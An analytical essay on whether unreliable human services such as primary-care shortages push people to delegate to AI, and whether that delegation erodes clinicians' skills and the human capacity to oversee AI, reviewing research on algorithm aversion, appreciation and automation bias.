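# Unreliable human services, reliance on AI, and the capacity for human oversight

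## The claim, step by step, and the terms it uses

People now ask AI systems many of the questions they used to ask a doctor, a financial adviser or a support agent. Some do this for convenience, and others because the human who should have helped them was wrong, slow, absent or dismissive. Separately, researchers on automation worry that people who hand their work to a machine may lose the practice they would need to notice its mistakes. Together, these two ideas form a causal argument that bad human service leads to weaker human control over AI. The argument is plausible, but it has several steps, and evidence for one step often doesn't support the next.

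*Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only*, a KFF Health News article, describes Tammy MacDonald, a patient near Boston whose doctor died suddenly in August 2025. She needed refills of her blood pressure medication and a follow-up appointment after a breast cancer scare. She called ten practices. None was taking new patients, and the few that offered her an appointment quoted waits of eighteen months to two years. In September the hospital network Mass General Brigham launched Care Connect, an app in which an AI agent asks patients about their symptoms and sends a doctor a summary with a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan. MacDonald spent about ten minutes with the agent and had a video appointment within a day or two. She used the app at least three more times, and one of those times she dealt only with the agent before going to a travel clinic for her shots.

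The rest of the example is invented. Suppose that the network, pleased with the results, lets the AI do the triage, which means deciding how urgent each case is and who needs a doctor. Over several years, the network doesn't replace doctors who retire. The remaining doctors read AI summaries all day and rarely take a patient's history from scratch. Then a software update makes the system underestimate the urgency of a certain kind of chest pain. The doctors may not notice, and if the network has to switch the system off, it may not have enough doctors to see every patient.

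Mass General Brigham has announced no such thing, and it plans to hire more doctors for Care Connect as needed. But Michael Barnett, one of the network's doctors, warned that spending on a cheaper AI-assisted service will erode morale and push more physicians out (Alabama Public Radio, 2025). Barnett is involved in a dispute over pay and staffing, and nobody has yet shown his prediction to be right. The model is spreading. *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) reports that Tampa General Hospital will open a similar service in early 2027 with K Health, the company that built Care Connect's software.

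The argument behind the invented half of the story has five premises:

1. When human providers are unreliable, people delegate more to AI.
2. When the AI then makes mistakes, people do not go back.
3. Delegation reduces the skill of the people who used to do the work.
4. Delegation reduces the number of people who can step in.
5. With less skill and fewer people, humans miss more AI errors and find it harder to take over when the AI fails.

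Some of these premises could be true while others are false. If people returned to human providers after every AI mistake, delegation would shrink again before anyone had lost much practice. Loss of skill and loss of staff can each weaken oversight, since a clinic can have plenty of doctors who are out of practice or only two excellent ones. The last three premises could all be true even if the first were false. A hospital that installs AI to save money runs the same risk as one that installs it because patients cannot get appointments. The first premise offers an explanation of why delegation spreads and suggests a possible remedy. If long waits drive people to AI, shorter waits should slow the shift.

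### Who delegates and who loses the skill

"People" in that list covers three roles. The client is the person who needs the service, here MacDonald. The provider is the person or organisation that delivers it, such as a doctor or a hospital network. (The EU's AI Act uses "provider" differently, to mean the company that makes an AI system.) The overseer is the person whose job is to check what the AI does. One person can hold two roles. For example, a Care Connect doctor treats patients and also checks the AI's suggestions.

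The person who delegates a task to AI is often not the person who loses the skill. MacDonald, for example, had no diagnostic skill to lose. If anyone falls out of practice, it will be the doctors, and the network chose the app, not them. Sometimes the client does not choose to use AI either. Rocco Giuliano, another Care Connect patient, told CBS News that he "didn't even know AI was involved".

This leaves a gap in the argument between the patient's choice and the doctor's skill. When a patient gives up on seeing a fully booked doctor and asks a chatbot, the next patient in the queue takes the slot, and the doctor is as busy as before. Where the waiting list is two years long, many patients could leave it without reducing any doctor's hours of practice. Their choices would weaken doctors' skills only if something else changed too. The easy cases might go to AI, so that doctors see a narrower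 range of patients, or the organisation might treat patients' willingness to use AI as a reason to build it into the doctors' own work. Either could happen, but neither follows from the patients' behaviour alone.

### Unreliability, advice and delegation

Provider unreliability means the failure of a human provider through error, inconsistency, delay, absence or dismissive treatment. Error and unavailability should have different effects. A patient who catches her doctor in a wrong diagnosis learns something about how accurate doctors are, but a patient who cannot get an appointment does not. MacDonald, for example, had no complaint about the judgement of doctors she never met. Someone who leaves a human provider over errors has compared the human with the AI and preferred the AI, and might well change back if the AI turned out worse. Someone who leaves because no human was available has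 made no such comparison, and still has no human to go back to after the AI makes a mistake.

Writers who blame poor access for chatbot use have the second patient in mind. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reported on a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats reliance on chatbots as more a sign of failing access than of a taste for technology. Poor access cannot be the whole explanation, because British people who used chatbots for health advice cited convenience (46%) more often than long waits (25%) in a survey by King's Health Partners (2026).

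Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision, rather than considering its advice and then deciding oneself. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), a set of experiments on financial and romantic choices, describes delegation as giving up control over a decision in exchange for a better result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility, so that somebody is accountable for the outcome.

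Researchers measure the two in different ways. For delegation they usually offer a choice: will you be paid according to your own forecasts or the model's? For advice they often use a quantity called weight on advice, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, define as follows:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far a person revises an estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0% if they ignore it to 100% if they adopt it. Someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears an estimate of 170 and revises the guess to 160 has a weight on advice of 50%. A person could weigh an algorithm's advice heavily and still refuse to let it decide, so a finding about advice does not apply to delegation without further evidence.

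In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an AI is advising or deciding. Helen Ireland, who manages the Care Connect programme, says its doctors make all the decisions about care, and on that description the AI only advises. But in December 2025 each doctor was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is roughly ten to twelve minutes per patient, including the time to question the AI's suggestion. A doctor who approved suggestions without considering them would in effect have delegated the decision to the AI.

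Two further terms describe how people respond to algorithms, meaning here any fixed procedure or computer model that produces a judgement. Algorithm aversion is choosing or trusting a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the term for forecasters who choose a human over a more accurate statistical model. The condition about performance excludes sensible preferences, such as a patient's preference for a good doctor over a poor chatbot. Some definitions omit this condition; MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* counts any reluctance to accept an algorithm's recommendations.

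Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. The same person can show both appreciation and aversion, favouring an algorithm's advice at first and abandoning the algorithm once it makes a mistake. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst's paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

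### Skill, checking and taking over

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, draws the same distinction between experts who lose expertise and trainees who never gain the basics. To detect deskilling, a researcher can test the same surgeon before and after a period of relying on AI. With never-skilling there is no earlier skill to measure, so the researcher has to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it. Never-skilling may also stay hidden for years, while older colleagues are there to catch what younger ones miss. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports a third possibility, "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the AI's errors as correct.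 Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* cautions that direct causal evidence of never-skilling in medical trainees is still lacking.

Automation bias is accepting a system's output, or missing what it failed to flag, without adequate checking. It can happen without any loss of skill. A highly skilled radiologist can accept a wrong reading on her first day with a new system because she is busy and the system is usually right. So an experiment in which experts miss AI errors does not show that AI has reduced their skill, because they may just not have checked carefully.

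Oversight capacity is the skill, time, information and authority people have to detect and correct AI errors. European law already requires some of this. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. But someone with the authority to decide may still have little control over the outcome. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A manager who approves one of three options drafted by an AI has formal authority, but the AI may have mostly determined the decision by selecting those options.

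The human backstop is the people who can take over a case or a whole service when the AI fails. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, treats this as a separate duty from checking the AI's work. It requires teams to set aside time to validate what the AI produces and also to be able to hand any delegated task back to people. A small group of alert specialists might check outputs well, but taking over a service requires enough people to handle its caseload. With the AI's help, Care Connect's 12 doctors each saw 40 to 50 patients a day, or about 480 to 600 in total. If a visit took twice as long without it, the same doctors could see only half as many.

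The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, proposes asking of every overseer whether "that human could still do the job without the AI". This is the right test for a backstop, but it is probably too strict for someone who only checks the AI's work. A patient can notice that a prescription names a drug she is allergic to without being able to prescribe anything. The argument's strength depends a good deal on how much of the skill needed to do a job is also needed to judge it, which is an empirical question.

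### Where the ideas come from

The first two premises belong to a line of research that began with the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting something about a person, such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later defined the clinical method as one in which an expert weighs the information informally. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the information. The formulas did better, and according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a review of Meehl's contribution, that conclusion "has stood up extremely well". Clinicians resisted it, which led later researchers to ask why people refuse help from a better method.

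Engineers and psychologists who studied automation in cockpits and control rooms started from the opposite worry, that operators would rely on it too much. The US aviation authority's *Automation* (FAA, 2003) adopts a definition of automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is the classic account of how automation leaves people with the hardest cases and too little practice to handle them. The last three premises come from this research.

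The five-step argument runs from the frustrated patient to the out-of-practice doctor, so it has to draw on both traditions, which fit together awkwardly. One has mostly studied people making forecasts, often with no training in the task and only a small bonus at stake, while the other has studied trained operators whose employers installed the automation.

### What would refute each premise

The claim that unreliable humans push people towards AI would be false if people who had experienced error, delay or dismissal delegated no more to AI than similar people who had not. A correlation alone would not settle this. People with chronic illnesses, for example, wait for more appointments and also have more questions to ask a chatbot, so waiting and chatbot use would be correlated even if waiting had no effect. Experiments that vary how reliable the human is would give better evidence, as would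 studies of whether chatbot use also fell in places where waits fell sharply.

The second premise would be false if people who saw an AI err went back to human providers, and stayed, in numbers large enough to cancel the original movement. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments count against the premise, since people who had watched a model make mistakes became less likely to choose it over an inferior human. But those people could choose a human. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Yorkshire patient whom an AI receptionist could not understand told a health watchdog they hung up and did not try to book. Because people can reject an AI without reaching a human, falling trust in AI is weaker evidence of a return to humans than it looks. For an organisation, going back would mean reassigning the work to staff, and *HAIF* warns that organisations under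 pressure to be productive keep raising the level of delegation to AI.

A more direct test of skill loss is whether people who have long relied on the AI do as well without it as comparable people who have not relied on it. If they do, the third premise is wrong for that skill. Their results with the AI don't count here, because a good system can hide a decline in its user's skill.

The staffing test compares how many people are qualified, available and allowed to take over in organisations that delegate to AI and in similar ones that do not. The fourth premise would fail if the organisations that delegate kept as many of these people. A fall in staff after AI arrives is not enough to support the premise. Massachusetts, for example, was short of primary care doctors before Care Connect existed, and the shortage was a reason for the app. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026)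 argues that a hospital or court can adopt AI and keep its human capacity if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains. If enough institutions did so, losses of skill and staff would result from neglect and would not be a necessary effect of delegation.

The last premise would be false if fewer or less practised overseers caught AI errors just as often and took over just as well. That could happen if catching errors depended mainly on time and good displays, or if checking work took little of the skill needed to do it. Better AI would not refute the premise, but it might make it matter less. Suppose an AI errs in 4 cases out of 100 and overseers catch half of the errors, so 2 reach patients. A later system errs in 1 case out of 100, and its overseers, now out of practice, catch only a tenth of the errors, so 0.9 per 100 cases reach patients. Fewer errors get through even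 though oversight has become much worse. This calculation leaves out how serious each error is and what happens during outages, when the clinic depends on however many people can still do the work without the system.

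## Whether people prefer algorithms or people before either has made a mistake

Anyone who claims that unreliable providers push people towards AI needs to know whether people preferred algorithms or humans beforehand. If most people already favoured algorithms, that preference could explain heavy use of AI even if human providers were reliable. If they favoured humans, heavy use would mean that something had overcome that preference. Experiments have found both preferences, partly because researchers have set different tasks and offered different humans as the alternative.

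### Taking advice and choosing a side

The best-known evidence that people start out favouring algorithms comes from Logg and colleagues. Their main measure was weight on advice, which runs from 0% for someone who ignores the advice to 100% for someone who adopts it. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and guessed again. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The average weight on advice was 45% with the algorithm label and 30% with the human one. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one.

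People also gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from a person when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how a stranger would judge a potential date (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, to forecast the dating result. On average, they expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight, but people gave it less.

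A forced choice between human and AI measures something different from how far people revise their guesses. If everyone in a group thought an algorithm slightly better than a person, all of them might choose it, even though labelling advice as the algorithm's would barely change their revisions. The result of a choice also depends on the alternative offered. In another of the experiments, 403 people had to estimate how a US state ranked for departing airline passengers, and chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the statistical model's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

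The drop occurred because people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's, while confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups. Even so, a majority chose the model. This agrees with the control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, where people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent.

Experts also showed less appreciation for algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups received algorithmic advice. The accuracy comparison used only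 three forecasts. The advice was badly wrong on one of them, about sanctions in response to a cyber attack, so ignoring it was not always a mistake.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice came from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 24% and the algorithm's a weight of 34%. Logg and colleagues calculate that weights of 50% for the person and 100% for the algorithm would have been most accurate.

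These results suggest that clients and providers differ in their initial preference for algorithms. A patient choosing between a doctor and an AI compares two outside advisers. A doctor reading an AI's suggested diagnosis compares it with her own judgement, and she is also an expert. Both conditions reduced appreciation of algorithms in the experiments. The evidence about patients is limited, however, because the human advisers in the experiments were mostly ordinary participants, and Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm. Their participants also had something much simpler in mind than a chatbot that discusses symptoms. When asked to define an algorithm, the largest group (42%) described mathematics, an equation or a calculation.

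### What hundreds of comparisons add up to

Two 2025 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, express preference as Cohen's d. This is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. A negative d means people preferred humans on average.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). If people gave a human adviser an average rating of 5.0 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of this size would put the AI at about 4.7. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen person rating the human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person rating the AI about 56% of the time,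 compared with 50% if there were no preference.

The average covers a very wide range. According to the detailed results that the team posted online under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, which is to say from strong aversion to strong appreciation. Some of the variation follows the type of AI, the domain, the year and the human on the other side:

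| Studies in which… | Average d | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| the AI was called a robot | −0.83 | 13 |
| the AI was called an algorithm | −0.24 | 215 |
| the AI was called an assistant | −0.22 | 98 |
| the AI had extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| the AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 | 86 |
| the domain was transport | −0.80 | 7 |
| the domain was law or public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| the domain was healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
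| the domain was operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| publication was in 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| publication was in 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 300 |
| the human was an expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| the human was not an expert | 0.01 | 83 |

The last two rows partly reconcile Logg and colleagues' findings with the literature on aversion. On average, people show no aversion to AI when the alternative is a non-expert, but they do when it is an expert, as a doctor would be. The rows on autonomy show that people were close to neutral about AI with limited autonomy and less comfortable with AI that acted largely on its own, so a finding that patients accept AI advice would probably overstate their willingness to delegate.

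The figures for robots and transport rest on very few results. The trend over time is based on more data and differs by type of response. In the most recent period, the figure for judgements of the AI's competence had reached 0.02, while the figure for behaviour, such as choosing or using the AI, was still −0.19. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from the business school where Valenzuela teaches, describes resistance as declining "especially since 2022", when ChatGPT appeared. But the newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so they can show only the beginning of any such effect. Part of the trend may also reflect researchers studying different tasks over time.

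Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. Studies that measured actual behaviour found a smaller penalty than the rest (−0.14 against −0.23), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the 21 results from field settings averaged −0.25.

The other meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), argues that people will prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Across 163 studies with 82,078 participants, the average d was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 where either failed. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting product sales as an example where both hold. It also reports that AI has matched or beaten people at diagnosing skin cancer,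 but that patients are reluctant to rely on it because they want someone to consider their own case.

The theory goes beyond common sense by claiming that people don't always prefer the adviser that seems more capable. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes data for checking this claim. Where AI seemed more capable but the task seemed personal, the average effect size was −0.43 after the team removed eight outliers, but this group had only 27 effect sizes. When the team divided the tasks differently, the group had 56 effect sizes and the average was still −0.36. The team also sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but neither property helped identify the tasks where people reliably preferred AI.

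One weakness of the theory is how the team measured perception. Coders, not the original participants, rated the 93 decision contexts for capability and personal treatment. People in different roles may see the same task differently. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter thinks of sorting CVs as impersonal, while the applicants think of their applications as very personal. A hospital network and its patients could disagree about triage in the same way, and the network decides whether to install the system.

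Neither average cleanly measures people's preferences before they see a mistake. Qin and colleagues included Dietvorst and colleagues' paper and others about algorithms that err, so some reactions to observed mistakes may have entered the pooled data. They included nothing published after 2022. The two teams also contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the reverse. An overall d depends heavily on which tasks researchers studied, so the medical experiments are a better guide for a question about patients.

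### Knowing the source and not knowing it

*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment in which 1,762 Americans imagined having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that the doctor did not use AI "such as ChatGPT", used it moderately, or used it extensively. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to seek the doctor's help averaged 0.50 with no mention of AI, 0.63 when the doctor avoided it, 0.34 with moderate use and about 0.30 with extensive use. Trust in the doctor also fell with AI use, and the pattern held across age, sex, education and political party.

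The headline estimate compares the two groups without AI to the two with it, which makes the penalty look larger than it would be in an ordinary clinic, because few doctors announce that they never use AI. Compared with the group that was told nothing about AI, the penalty for moderate use was 0.16 points, which is still large. The wording probably matters as well. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and participants weren't told whether it made Doctor M more accurate, so some may have concluded that a doctor who consults it is less competent. The gap was smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

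People can show the same reluctance when they make real decisions. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free diagnosis of their stress level. The sign-up rate was 40% when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

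The results differ when people don't know the source. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into high and low accuracy. Members of the public could not tell the AI's answers from the doctors', guessing right about half the time. In a second experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. Their average trustworthiness ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85, respectively.

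Only the accurate AI answers did significantly better than the doctors'. The inaccurate ones did not differ significantly from the doctors', which is alarming because readers trusted worse answers just as much. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers selected the best AI answers by accuracy and did not do the same for the doctors' replies. The doctors' replies were also short forum posts, some with typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand, so a preference for clear writing could explain part of the result.

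A third experiment restored labels naming a source for each answer. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI", but the labels otherwise made little difference. Physicians showed a similar pattern. Six who did not know the source rated AI and doctors' answers about equally, while three who did know rated the AI's answers lower. The label may not explain the whole gap, because these were different physicians and the three had already assessed the AI's answers once.

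Chen and Cui's result and Shekar and colleagues' are compatible, because responses to a label reflect what people believe about AI doctors in general, while responses in a blind test reflect what they think of a particular text. Someone who opens a chatbot knows the source before reading the answer, so both kinds of judgment matter, and a good answer may reduce the initial reluctance. Giuliano, the Care Connect patient, did not know AI was involved, which puts him closer to the blind condition, so his use of the service is not evidence that he preferred AI.

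### The ideal doctor and the available one

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint survey of 3,000 US adults to study what would make patients accept AI when they know it is involved. Respondents imagined going to a medical facility with a rash, where an AI would analyse a photograph and give a first diagnosis. Each respondent compared six pairs of visits whose features varied randomly, so that the researchers could infer from the choices how much each feature counted.

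People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, added 11.1 points. The AI's performance had the largest effect. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one that matched a general practitioner raised the chance of choosing the visit by 19.1 points, and one that outperformed specialists raised it by 32.5.

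Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, more than having a human present, but that ranking depends on the range of performance the survey offered. Improving an AI that was already as good as a general practitioner until it was better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than adding a clinician did. The order of the other features is not settled either. In a separate survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, information about regulatory approval raised the odds that people would intend to use an AI device by 73%, and information about high performance raised them by 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

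The conjoint survey cannot show whether people prefer AI to a doctor, because every visit it offered used AI. Cost and waiting time were also the same for every visit, so respondents did not have to pay more or wait longer to have a clinician present. Nicholson Price, a law professor and one of the survey's authors, warned in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* that health systems should not assume clinicians will have the time or skill to check the AI at each visit, or "even be available at all".

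The medical experiments have the same gap. Doctor M had average skill and, as far as participants knew, a free appointment. The human in the stress diagnosis was as easy to get as the computer. Only the HealthTap replies came from doctors as people actually encountered them, answering a stranger's question briefly and with no chance to ask anything back. AI came out ahead only in that comparison, but participants weren't told whether a doctor or AI had written each reply, so we can't tell whether the doctors' brevity or the missing label made the difference.

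A patient can prefer a doctor to an AI and still prefer an AI to no help. Most of the experiments test the first preference, but someone facing an eighteen-month wait for a doctor is choosing between an AI and no help. Chatbot use can therefore rise without anyone's preferences changing. None of these experiments offered the same people a doctor today, a doctor in six months and an AI today, which could have separated preference from availability.

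## How people react when an algorithm and a person make the same mistake

People who use a service eventually see it make a mistake, and the first two premises both depend on how they react. For them to hold, mistakes by human providers must push people towards AI, and mistakes by AI must not push them back. The best-known experiments on this question found nearly the opposite.

### Betting on a model or on a person

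In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers for an MBA programme. The participants predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates on a measure of grades, peers' respect and early career success, using details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model also predicted these rankings from the same details.

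The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. A control group saw no forecasts. A "human" group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off they had been. A "model" group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the right answers, and a "model-and-human" group made their own forecasts and saw both results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten students, so it measured whether people would delegate the whole task to the model.

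Four more experiments varied this design. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human group and changed the payment rule. In Studies 3a and 3b, people recruited online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Study 4 used MBA students again, but the alternative to the model was now a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. The last two columns of the table cover only people who saw both the model and the human perform in the practice rounds.

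| Study | People | Task | The human | Average error, model and human | Saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students | the participant | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 61 of 90 |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students | the participant | 22.6 and 29.1 percentiles | 165 of 206 |
| 3a | 410 | airline passengers | the participant | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | 92 of 99 |
| 3b | 1,036 | airline passengers | the participant | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | 232 of 257 |
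| 4 | 354 | MBA students | a stranger | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 60 of 89 |

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen both the model and the human perform, although 610 of those 741 people (82%) had seen the model make the smaller average error. Among only the people who had seen the model do better, the effect remained significant in three experiments but not in Study 3a (p = 0.111). Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

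The 82% figure counts people whose 10 or 15 practice rounds favoured the model on average, whether or not they noticed. In Study 1, the model beat people by less than four percentiles on forecasts that were typically off by more than twenty, and people who saw both were about equally confident in the model (2.63 on a five-point scale) and in themselves (2.66). In the airline task, the humans' error was nearly double the model's, and people in Study 3b noticed, rating their confidence in the model at 3.36 and in themselves at 2.90.

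The reaction against the model was also weaker in the airline task. The reported test results imply that the correlation between having seen both the model and the human perform and choosing the human was about 0.38 in Study 1, but 0.12 and 0.15 in Studies 3a and 3b, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The experiments also differed in their participants and payment rules, so the size of the model's advantage may not fully explain the difference. But Dietvorst and colleagues expect that people would stay with the model if its advantage were large enough.

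Some people still chose the model after seeing it err. Among participants in Study 3b who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Whose mistakes people forgave

In Studies 1 to 3 the human forecaster was the participant, so the experiments compared forgiving a machine with forgiving oneself. People know what they were thinking when they made a bad guess and can resolve to do better, but they don't have the same access to a doctor's reasoning. Study 2 shows how much self-confidence matters. When people were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, which made the task look easier, they became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, though their confidence in the model hardly changed.

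In Study 4, which comes closest to a client judging a provider, people who had seen the stranger's forecasts had less confidence in the stranger than those who hadn't. Averaged across the groups, the difference was about 0.2 points and significant, compared with about 0.4 points for the model among people who had seen the model's forecasts. People who had seen the stranger's forecasts were not significantly less likely to choose the stranger, although a null result from 354 people cannot rule out a modest effect.

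People had also noticed human errors in the earlier experiments. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17, when the true figures were about 6 and 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and people who had made their own practice forecasts expected to get 8 right, both roughly half the control group's estimates. On this measure people learned as much from human mistakes as from the model's, but only the model's mistakes changed their bets.

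Part of the explanation may be that people treated the human as the default. After seeing the model perform, they were on average about as confident in it as in the human, yet most bet on the human. Most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human.

People were more willing to bet on the model's forecasts over a stranger's than over their own, as in Logg and colleagues' airline experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger among people whose forecasts it threatens to replace. In a clinic those people are the doctors, so an AI mistake that makes a doctor reluctant to use the system might bother her patients less.

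Even Study 4 was quite unlike a medical appointment. The stranger was an anonymous volunteer with no expertise in admissions, and at most ten dollars depended on the choice. The human forecaster usually made larger mistakes than the model, so the two did not make the same mistakes, and people's tolerance of the human's is more striking as a result. Because no participant saw a flawless model, the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of seeing the model err from the effect of seeing it make forecasts at all.

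### Losing and regaining trust over several rounds

Experiments that give people advice repeatedly can show whether they return to an algorithm or a person after a mistake, which a single bet cannot. However, these experiments measure how much weight people give to advice, not whether they delegate the decision.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice over automated advice. After bad advice, however, people reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. According to a press release about an earlier conference version, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), participants made 14 forecasts about scheduling hospital operating rooms, with help from either an "advanced computer system" or a person experienced in the work, and received bad advice in the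 seventh round. The release states that people rapidly stopped using the computer's advice, while the published abstract claims only that their use of it fell more than their use of the human's advice.

An experiment in *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) came closer to giving both advisers the same mistake. Prahl analysed data from 308 people who made 20 forecasts for a hospital, such as what share of its latex gloves should be small sizes. Halfway through, each person got a new adviser, described as either experienced medical staff or a software program. The new adviser gave good advice for five rounds and bad advice in the sixth and eighth. Prahl set the advice in each round to be a fixed percentage better or worse than the participant's own forecast, so both kinds of adviser were equally accurate.

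After the first piece of bad advice, the weight people gave to the adviser fell by these amounts from its average over the previous six rounds:

| New adviser | Previous adviser | Fall in weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| software | human | 27 percentage points |
| software | software | 11 percentage points |
| human | human | 20 percentage points |
| human | software | 8 percentage points |

Prahl concludes from these results that people judge automation more harshly than humans, and even more so when it replaces a human. The middle two rows complicate the first conclusion. When the new adviser was the same kind as the old one, the human's advice lost more weight than the software's, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Software was penalised heavily only when it had replaced a human.

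Prahl attributes this to a contrast effect, in which people who have just dealt with a human become more aware of what they expect from a machine. Alternatively, software that replaced a human may have lost more because people relied on it more at first. In the first three rounds after the switch, they gave it a weight of 54%, compared with 44% for a human who had replaced software. Under either explanation, a clinic that replaces a familiar nurse with an AI should expect the AI's first visible error to reduce people's reliance on it more than the same error would if the clinic were only changing software. The extra loss may not last, however. Averaged over the last four rounds, it was about 6 points and no longer significant at the 5% level.

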